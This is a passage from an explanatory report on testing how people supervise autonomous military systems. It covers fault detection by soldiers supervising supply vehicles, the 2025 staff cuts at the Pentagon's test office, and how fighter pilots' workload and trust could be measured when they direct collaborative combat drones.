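Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 87.5 per cent becomes 1.15. A d′ of 0 means that soldiers stop correct detours as often as they stop faults. With the second display, they stop more faults, mainly because they are more willing to press "stop", but they are worse at telling faults from correct behaviour. The second display might still be the better choice if losing a vehicle is far worse than a late delivery.

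#### From the simulator to the mission

A successful mission can hide faults that the supervisor missed. If a unit sends four vehicles but needs only three loads, it succeeds even when the supervisor loses one vehicle at the bridge. Testers who looked only at mission success would pass a system whose supervisors miss a quarter of silent faults. The count of missed faults doesn't account for the unit's spare vehicle, so testers need both figures, along with the number of missions that failed because of a missed fault.

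They also need to check the simulator against reality, as NASA did with its drone pilots. Twelve new soldiers could each supervise real vehicles on a test range, while a safety officer uses a separate switch to stop any vehicle that gets too close to the bridge. Twelve people are too few to estimate a miss rate, but enough to show whether soldiers respond much more slowly in the field than in the simulator.

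Finally, the result applies only to the software version the soldiers used. According to the guidebook, some systems are expected to receive updates weekly or even daily, and the manual extends testing into a system's years in service. An update that helps the vehicle cross streams could also make it harder for supervisors to predict. Recruiting 48 soldiers every week would be impractical, but testers could put the prediction questions to a dozen trained users after each major update and repeat the fault trials if the scores fall.

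### When test results change the verdict

An operational test can end a weapon programme. Jones (2025), in *After DOT&E*, describes the Sergeant York, a 1980s anti-aircraft gun that misidentified a latrine's exhaust fans as enemy aircraft and fired at them during an operational test. The Pentagon cancelled the gun shortly after DOT&E judged it ineffective. The problem was the gun's failure to identify targets, which anyone watching could see.

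Poor situation awareness is easier to overlook. Green and colleagues describe a 1988 study by Endsley that compared an old avionics system with a new one. An objective test of awareness showed that the new targeting system made operators better at finding enemy aircraft. Such a result can support a decision to replace equipment because it compares the two systems directly and doesn't depend on which one the pilots liked. However, it came from a study, not from the final test before a purchase.

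Green and colleagues find that operational tests measure situation awareness inconsistently and rarely objectively, although these tests are the last chance to find problems with awareness before a system goes into wide use. Weak measurement makes it hard for an evaluator to fail a system for poor awareness. If the mission succeeds and the crews say they felt well informed, the evaluator has no grounds to do so.

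A good test also needs someone to act on it, and the Army had not heeded the warnings from Patriot's operational tests.

### Cuts at the test office

On 27 May 2025, less than six months after the manual came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at DOT&E. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 staff, 82 civilian and 12 military. The order cut that number by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. (Jones puts the number of civilians before the cut at 118, which may include vacant posts.) The order also ended the office's contractor support, and Jones says any new contract would need a fresh justification and a review by the deputy secretary.

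The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Even if each of the 52 lost civilian posts cost $250,000 a year, they would account for only $13 million, so the rest would have to come from contractors and from programmes that the office ran. The cuts matter for tests of operators because, according to Jones, the office's civilians, military staff and contractors included specialists in human systems integration.

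Hegseth cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. In the memo, as quoted by DefenseScoop, he told the office to eliminate such functions immediately and keep to its core legal duty. Jones gives a fuller argument for change. Programme managers complained of long uncertainty and of demands for new tests late in development, when changes are expensive. Jones wants testing to run continuously from early development, with the services responsible for more of it. He points to a Senate proposal that, for software-heavy systems, would end DOT&E's power to approve test plans in advance but keep its open access to the data.

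Earlier testing would help operators, as Patriot's history suggests. But the order cuts staff without providing for the earlier tests, and the evidence that DOT&E delayed programmes is thin. Jones himself cites a 2015 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO found that DOT&E had significant disputes with fewer than 10 per cent of programmes from 2010 to 2014, and that most of those disputes had only modest effects on cost and schedule. In the few serious cases, such as the F-35 fighter, the GAO considered DOT&E's concerns valid.

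The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that a smaller testing office can oversee less, and that the money wasted on faulty weapons will eventually far exceed the savings from the cuts. In October 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous" and said they put oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

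One effect is that DOT&E has already dropped programmes from its oversight list. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren names among them the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, one of the Army's highest-priority programmes, intended to supplement or replace part of its Black Hawk helicopter fleet. When a programme leaves the list, its service can still run operational tests, and the manual's requirements on users don't depend on the list. But DOT&E no longer has to approve the test plan, so an outsider is less likely to ask why it includes only two operators or measures only the machine's workload.

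It will take longer to find out whether worse systems reach soldiers as a result, because many of the affected programmes are years from regular use. A GAO review of the test office may produce better evidence sooner. In August 2026, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter about the review. The letter cited a press report that the Pentagon was cutting the test office's budget by 80 per cent. For the human side of testing, the most useful figures would be how many test plans for autonomous systems still include typical users and injected faults, and how many of those plans a human factors specialist has reviewed.

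## Fighter pilots directing uncrewed aircraft

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force wants to send into battle alongside its fighters, will need such test plans. A fighter pilot will direct one or more of these drones from the cockpit. The pilot also has to fly her own aircraft, watch for missiles and talk to the rest of her formation, whereas a remote assistant at a robotaxi company can give a car her full attention while helping it.

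The Air Force has ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants the first to enter service around the end of the decade and at least 500 in its fleet by 2032. F-22 pilots are expected to be the first to direct them from the air.

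### What the pilot commands and what the aircraft decides

According to Military Aerospace, the pilot gives the drone a task, such as moving to a waypoint or starting a coordinated manoeuvre, and the drone's software works out how to carry it out within fixed limits. In February 2026, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for a CCA in tests. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* lists tactical manoeuvres, waypoint changes, a combat air patrol and engaging an airborne threat among the tasks.

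Weapons have a separate rule. In July, a YFQ-44A, the prototype of the Fury, fired a missile at a virtual target, and Air Force Materiel Command emphasised that humans keep oversight of weapon release. "Oversight" could mean that the pilot must approve each shot (in the loop) or that she can stop one (on the loop). Testers need to know which, because a pilot with only a veto has to notice a bad shot in time, as Patriot crews had to.

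The pilot also has to understand what the drone is doing. Suppose she sends one north to patrol, and ten minutes later it turns for home. It may be short of fuel, it may have lost its data link, or its software may have mistaken a harmless radar signal for a threat. She would want to overrule it only in the last case, and she has to work out which case it is while flying towards the enemy herself.

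### The flights of 2026

In the spring, a pilot in the cockpit of an F-35 used a tablet to command an airborne MQ-20 drone. The F-35 stayed on the ground, according to a statement from General Atomics (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* reports that the commands went through a satellite and that the drone sent back its location, altitude and velocity. Autonodyne, which makes the tablet's software, says the drone flew for 3.5 hours. The Aviationist's *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing* (2026) says it was unclear whether the fighter later joined the drone in the air.

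General Atomics said that the event "validated the hardware, software, networks" and other systems needed for such teams. That is a fair claim about the equipment, but the pilot was in a parked jet and did not have to fly while giving orders. Neither company reported how many orders the pilot gave, how many were mistakes or how busy the pilot was.

During the summer, crewed fighters flew alongside both CCA prototypes without controlling them. A pilot first controlled one from a fighter in early October, when an F-22 pilot directed "a single YFQ-44A" (Air Force, quoted in D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot gave high-level orders, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This was much closer to the real job, because the pilot also had to fly a fighter. In *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls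 unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, Stassis (2026) names the units that took part and says the Air Force will use the data for software integration and developmental testing. She does not report the pilot's workload, whether the pilot flew the F-22 less well while giving orders, or whether the drone needed correcting. The Air Force may have measured all of this without announcing it.

In November, several CCAs used Hivemind software to fly in formation and carry out tactics for fighting beyond visual range (Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). If drones can coordinate among themselves, a pilot may be able to direct a whole formation with one order, as the OFFSET commander did with the swarm. That commander's workload rose when groups broke down and robots needed individual attention, so a formation is easier to direct while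 it holds together.

The largest event came at the end of the year, when two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, an exercise in which they were to join crewed fighters in a larger mission. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the unit preparing CCAs for service, who expected the exercise to build "intangibles like trust in the CCA". He considered those lessons as valuable as finding out whether the radio and the buttons work. On 3 December, the Air Force confirmed only that the drones had left for the exercise, so there were no results yet on how the pilots performed.

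Bartlett's unit addresses a common weakness of early tests, which is their reliance on engineers or test pilots. In April, the unit's own airmen ran an exercise with the YFQ-44A from start to finish without that help, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. These airmen are still specialists in the new aircraft, but they are closer to its eventual users than its designers are.

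### A warning about data and an unsettled ratio

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey told a military simulation conference that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Cropsey is the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, which also oversees testing. He said that mental load was already overwhelming operators in general, but he gave no measurements. He proposed making the pilot's decisions intuitive and compared the ideal controls to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use.

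Simple controls would help the pilot, but they can hide information she needs. A tablet that shows only a green symbol for each drone would put little strain on her until one turned for home without explanation. Bainbridge's demand that automatic systems "fail obviously" applies here too. Designers have to reduce the data on the display while still showing why each drone behaves as it does.

Cropsey spoke after the production orders, and the Air Force has still not said clearly how many drones one pilot will direct. Trevithick cites proposals from three to eight per fighter. The number has moved a good deal:

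- In 2023, the general in charge of Air Combat Command wanted to begin testing with one drone per fighter and "see where it takes us" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ACC Boss*).
- The Air Force's plan that year was for 1,000 drones, two for each of 500 fighters. By September 2024 it was considering more, as Rosenberg (2024), in *AFA 2024*, reported.
- In January 2025, Air Force general Joe Kunkel said of the workable ratio that "it's bigger than we thought". On the same day, Lockheed Martin's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, said an F-35 could already control up to eight drones. Both statements are in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*.

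The number of drones assigned to each fighter also determines how many fighters a drone fleet can equip. At three drones per fighter, 500 drones would equip about 167 fighters, and at eight, about 63, leaving aside spares and aircraft under repair.

The makers have reasons to be confident. The drones fly themselves, so the pilot should need to give only occasional orders. Lockheed Martin (2025) described an earlier F-22 flight as a step towards single-seat aircraft that command drones through "simple and intuitive interfaces". Pessimistic estimates of how many machines one person can handle also come partly from experiments with much less capable robots. Drone light shows, in which one operator may launch hundreds of aircraft, are weak evidence about combat because the drones follow a script and do not come under fire.

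Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, argued in 2022 that a CCA's success would depend more on how well it works with people than on its weapons and sensors. Losey (2022) reports in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* that she wanted operators involved early and the Air Force to make sure that directing drones would not overwhelm them. The institute also argued in *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that developers had largely concentrated on taking the human out of the machine. That work was necessary, because a drone that can't fly safely by itself would need constant attention, but it doesn't establish how much attention a capable drone needs.

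### What a demonstration can't show

The October flight was the first in which an F-22 pilot directed a Fury in the air. It showed that this is possible, but a single success is compatible with a very wide range of failure rates, so it can't show how often pilots would fail.

Repeating the demonstration would narrow that range only for the same easy conditions. In a test, by contrast, the testers choose conditions in which the pilot might fail, and record how performance changes across them. For CCAs, they would vary at least the number of drones, the number of threats and the failures the pilot has to handle. They also need to combine these conditions, because a pilot who can manage four drones on a quiet patrol, and can easily deal with a broken drone when it is the only one she has, may still lose track of the situation when a drone fails during a missile attack.

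Taiclet's figure of eight drones needs the same scrutiny. An F-35 may be able to send orders to eight drones even if its pilot would take two minutes to notice that one had stopped carrying them out.

The operators in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation and the pilots in the *FleetScape* simulator study lost track of some of their drones, even though they had no aircraft of their own to fly. A fighter pilot would therefore probably manage fewer drones than they did, unless CCAs need much less attention than the drones in those experiments. The fan-out formula also leaves out the work of flying, since it assumes that the operator has nothing else to do.

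### Measuring trust in flight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme studied pilots in real aircraft. ACE developed software to handle dogfights (air combat within visual range) while the pilot on board managed the wider battle. This works only if the pilot trusts the software enough to look away from the dogfight, so the researchers set out to measure that trust.

Test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 training jets at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses (I-Connect007's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*). The researchers hoped these signals would offer clues about whether a pilot trusted the software (Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*). They also wanted to know whether pilots left the software alone or took over the controls (Corridor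 Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*).

SoarTech, which led the first phase of the trust research, modeled pilots' trust using their physiological data and their interactions with the system. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes the next step as comparing that trust with what the dogfighting software could do. Without this comparison, a trust score can't show whether a pilot trusts the software too much.

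Physiological data are particularly hard to interpret in a fighter. Hard turns raise a pilot's heart rate whether or not she trusts the person or system flying the aircraft, so testers have to compare the same manoeuvre under human and automatic control. The phase of the fight also matters. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) examined how pilots' workload varied between phases of combat manoeuvres while an autonomous pilot flew.

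In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which reports work that ACE partly funded, Smith and Schnell found that with an "attention calibration system", pilots performed their tasks better, trusted the automation more and had a lower cognitive workload. The better performance is the most useful finding, because higher trust is good only if the automation is trustworthy.

ACE's results may not carry over to CCAs. A pilot inside an aircraft that software is flying feels every turn, and her life depends on it, while a pilot directing a drone from miles away sees a symbol on a screen. The remote pilot may intervene less because she has less to lose, or more because she can't tell what the drone is doing.

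### Questionnaires and behaviour

Testers might give the pilot a questionnaire with statements such as "I can count on the drone to stay in position" to rate from 1 to 7. Questionnaires are inexpensive and can reveal doubts that never affected what she did. But as with workload ratings, one dramatic mistake near the end may skew her ratings for the whole flight.

During the flight, testers can count how often a pilot cancels the drone's actions, time how long she goes without checking on it, and see how much of her other work she gets done. These behaviours measure reliance, which can differ from trust. A pilot who is dodging a missile may leave a drone alone because she has no time to correct it. Another may trust her drone completely but check it every minute because her orders require it. Measuring both trust and reliance lets testers separate these cases.

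Trust also affects workload. A pilot who doesn't trust her drones may keep checking and correcting them, doing much of the work that autonomy was supposed to save. She could then be busier with four reliable drones she doesn't trust than with six she does.

### Is the trust calibrated?

To judge calibration, testers compare how much the pilot relies on the drone with how well the drone performs, and they do this in several conditions. In this invented example, two pilots supervise a drone through 100 decisions in each condition:

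| Condition | Drone's decisions that are correct | Decisions pilot A leaves to the drone | Decisions pilot B leaves to the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Enemy jamming | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Faulty sensor | 30% | 35% | 65% |
| Average | 68% | 68% | 68% |

On average, both pilots rely on the drone exactly as often as it is right, but only pilot A adjusts to the conditions. Pilot B interferes with a drone that is working well and leaves a faulty one alone. If the testers had flown only in normal conditions, they couldn't have told pilot A from someone who trusts the drone blindly. An exercise in which the drones work well all week has the same weakness, even if every pilot ends it trusting them.

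The percentages can match even when the pilot intervenes in the wrong cases. With the faulty sensor, the drone gets 30 decisions right and 70 wrong. Pilot A could leave 35 wrong decisions alone and cancel all 30 correct ones, and her row in the table would look just as good. Testers therefore have to check each decision, as in the supply vehicle trial, and count the mistakes she stops and the correct actions she cancels.

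Testers also need to know how well the pilot would have decided without the drone's software. A drone that is wrong one time in five may still be worth not overriding if a pilot under attack would be wrong one time in three. In some runs, the pilot should therefore make the same decisions without the software, as a baseline.

### What data would settle the ratio

Cropsey wants trial and error to happen in the virtual world before anyone risks a life, and a simulator is the right place to start. Ordinary F-22 pilots could fly whole missions with no drones, then with one, three, five and eight, against either few or many threats. As in the supply vehicle trial, some missions would have no fault, some an announced fault and some a silent one.

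Testers would record how well pilots fly and protect their own aircraft, as well as how they manage the drones. A workload questionnaire such as NASA-TLX could help to explain the results, but shouldn't decide them. The figures below are invented:

| Drones per pilot | Share of drones that complete their tasks | Average number that complete their tasks | Missions in which the pilot's own fighter is lost |
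|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 2.85 | 3% |
| 5 | 80% | 4.0 | 4% |
| 8 | 45% | 3.6 | 9% |

Here the pilot can give orders to eight drones, but they accomplish less than five would, and her own aircraft is in more danger than it would be with no drones. The choice between three and five depends on how the Air Force values the extra work the drones do against the extra risk to the pilot. Commanders should decide that before they see the results, or they may choose whichever measure favours the ratio they already wanted.

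Some of these differences would take far more trials to detect than others. If pilots missed 10 per cent of silent faults with three drones and 50 per cent with eight, testers would need about 20 faults at each ratio for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If pilots missed 20 per cent with eight drones, testers would need about 200 faults at each ratio. To distinguish fighter losses of 3 and 4 per cent, they would need about 5,300 missions at each ratio, far too many to run with real pilots. They could instead build a statistical model from the pilots' measured responses, as was done for the drone avoidance standard, and run it through many thousands of simulated fights.

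A smaller number of real flights would then show whether pilots respond as they did in the simulator. October's flight with one drone could be the first of these if the Air Force recorded response times and mistakes. Later flights would need several drones, and simulated faults that the pilot doesn't know about in advance. So far, pilots have mostly used touchscreen tablets as controls, and if the Air Force replaces them, testers will have to repeat at least some of the tests.

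The number of drones a pilot can direct may also change during a mission. A pilot might direct eight on the way to a fight and only two once it begins. The American services want to be able to pass control of drones back and forth, and CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* raises the possibility that command centres, and not only pilots, will direct them. The Air Force is also considering CCAs for the F-15E, which has a second crew member who could take over the drones. Any of these arrangements would reduce the pilot's workload, but whoever receives six drones in the middle of a battle has to work out in seconds what each one is doing, so the handover needs a separate test.
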